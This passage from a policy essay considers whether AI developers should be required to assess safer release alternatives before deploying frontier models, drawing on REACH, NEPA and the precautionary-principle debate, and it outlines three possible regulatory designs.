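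These proposals would have little effect under a law like REACH, which doesn't count alternatives that exist only on paper or in the laboratory. A duty to describe alternatives would at least get them listed. Neither rule would do much to get them built, which is what Ashford wanted regulation to achieve. To get them built, a government would have to fund the research or keep some agents off the market until a safer design existed.

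### The argument over precaution for AI

Whether states should impose such a duty depends partly on how far precaution applies to AI. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already obliges states to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. They base this on the precautionary principle, which they treat as a general principle of international law, together with states' duty to protect the right to life.

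The weak point is the principle's legal status, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact contours. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That supports treating the risk as real, but it doesn't settle what the law requires. A duty to reduce the risk also wouldn't by itself require a state to compare options. As under the Rio Declaration, a state could meet that duty by requiring better safeguards on whatever developers had already decided to build.

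*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market US think tank, argues that frameworks based on the precautionary principle were designed for older systems that analyse large datasets and are poorly suited to generative models. It favours regulating specific applications case by case, and warns that precaution can distort priorities, protect established firms and hold back innovation. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another US think tank, has argued since 2019 that policymakers should start by assuming that most innovation is beneficial and deal with problems as they arise.

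AEI's preference for regulating specific applications would make an alternatives assessment easier, because an application has a defined function. For example, an assessor can compare an AI system that screens medical scans with a radiologist. But regulating applications would not have covered the incidents of 2026, in which agents did damage before anyone had sold them for a particular purpose. Waiting for problems to arise is reasonable when a company can reverse the harm, for instance by correcting a chatbot's bad tax advice. It is a poor plan when anyone can download a model's parameters, because the company cannot recall the copies.

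Critics on the other side think companies already take too much risk. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer want developers to estimate the total risk to society and stop any approach whose risk exceeds its expected benefits. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superhuman AI likely to end in disaster. Companies have since revised the safety frameworks they reviewed. Their test would include the planned release's benefits, which would improve on many reviews. But a developer could pass it while ignoring an option with nearly the same benefits and half the risk.

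Both supporters and critics of precaution have reason to favor an alternatives assessment. It includes what would be lost by withholding a model, which critics say regulators ignore, and regulators can use it to rule out a needlessly dangerous option even if people disagree about the probability of extinction. People will still disagree when the safer option is much less useful, because those who think catastrophe is likely will accept a large loss of benefits and others won't.

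### What makes the comparison hard

A general-purpose model has no single function, and its uses can multiply after the review. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and added a section on "dots" to the model's system card on 29 September (OpenAI, 2026). Dots are agents that run continuously and use Astra to handle whatever their users need. A comparison of alternatives finished by the release date might have treated long unsupervised work as a minor use.

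Developers can avoid part of this problem by assessing the dangerous ability instead of the whole model. In the hypothetical release, the assessor would ask who needs a model that writes exploits, and what else would serve those people. Ordinary office users don't need it, so blocking it does them little harm as long as the screening makes few mistakes. This approach works less well when the same skill is both useful and dangerous, as when a programmer has to understand a flaw to repair it.

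The developer would usually choose the options as well, so it could exclude alternatives by defining its purpose narrowly, as an agency can in a statement of purpose and need under NEPA. A company whose stated purpose is to offer the most capable model on the market has excluded every less capable one. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI regards sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, which also gives it a reason to favour options that keep those sales. Outside evaluators could propose other options, but they would need access to the model and time to study it.

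There is little time between releases to assess alternatives. OpenAI launched new models on at least six dates between 3 September and 17 November, according to its list of releases and other announcements. An environmental impact statement takes years. Even the assessment by Apollo Research, an independent evaluator working inside OpenAI, will occupy six people for four months, as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If every launch needed a study of that size, the studies would soon overlap.

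A developer could instead assess a family of models once and update the comparison when something important changes. OpenAI already reviews some models this way. For example, its *Deployment safety* page lists the review of GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. But many small changes could add up without any one of them prompting a new comparison.

A developer may lose customers to a less careful rival, but it may also overstate that risk to justify the release it wanted. A company that compares only its own options can also overlook a problem the whole industry shares. Mehta gives the example of a technique that gets around one company's safeguards and also works on similar systems elsewhere. If every developer picked the same design because it seemed safest, one unknown flaw could affect them all.

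### Three ways to write the duty

Legislators could require more or less than this. The first design in the table follows NEPA. The second requires the developer to justify its choice but gives the regulator no power to block it, and the third follows REACH. All three are sketches for the hypothetical release.

| | Describe | Compare | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Before the first outside access | Before a large training run, and again before outside access | The same two points, but only for models expected to reach a high danger threshold |
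| Who chooses the options | The developer, which must answer reasonable outside proposals | The developer and an independent evaluator, from a required minimum list | The regulator sets the list, and anyone may add to it |
| Burden of proof | Critics must show that a reasonable option is missing | The developer must justify choosing a riskier option | The developer must show that no suitable safer option exists |
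| Risks added to the review | Misuse and loss of control under other forms of release, lost benefits, displacement | The same, plus harm during training and internal use | The same as for comparing, with stronger evidence |

Under a duty to describe, the company would publish its estimates for vetted access and a three-month delay, and could then release the model to everyone as planned. The new information would mostly concern lost benefits and displacement. Customers and journalists could question the choice, but NEPA's record gives little evidence on how often such pressure changes a decision.

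A duty to compare alternatives would fill more of the table because it would apply before training. The company would have to explain, for example, why a training run needs internet access. An independent evaluator could add the option of having the company search for flaws itself. The strength of the justification would still depend on the quality of the evidence, and before training most of that evidence would come from earlier models.

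A duty to refuse would change the decision most when a company wants to take more risk than its competitors. OpenAI chose to limit GPT-6 Astra's most dangerous cyber work to vetted users, and the regulator might well have required the same. But a company that planned to give everyone those abilities would have to prove that vetted access couldn't serve its legitimate users.

The regulator would also have to decide how much performance a developer should give up. A company could claim that no weaker model is suitable because none matches its own on every test, but the lead chromate ruling rejected that standard for pigments. The ruling doesn't settle whether a model would be close enough if it scored two points lower on computer use, or if it failed at a tenth of the hardest scientific tasks.

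Another difficulty is that a rival may already sell a model that does the same work with less danger. A strict rule could then keep the newcomer out and leave the rival without competition. Pigment makers face the same rule, but paint buyers can usually choose among several suppliers, while few companies can build a frontier model. The regulator could reduce the problem by counting only options the applicant could carry out itself, though it would then sometimes approve a model more dangerous than one already on sale.

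Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that private companies shouldn't decide alone what is safe enough, and that independent bodies should help set the thresholds. They want refusal to be a real possibility when a model approaches an intolerable level of risk. A regulator required to compare alternatives would need the same independence, as well as a rule for untested options. If it counted missing evidence in favour of a new design, it could push developers from a model with known faults to one with unknown faults, as factories once moved from trichloroethylene to n-propyl bromide. If it demanded years of testing first, it would keep safer alternatives from competing with the agents already on sale.
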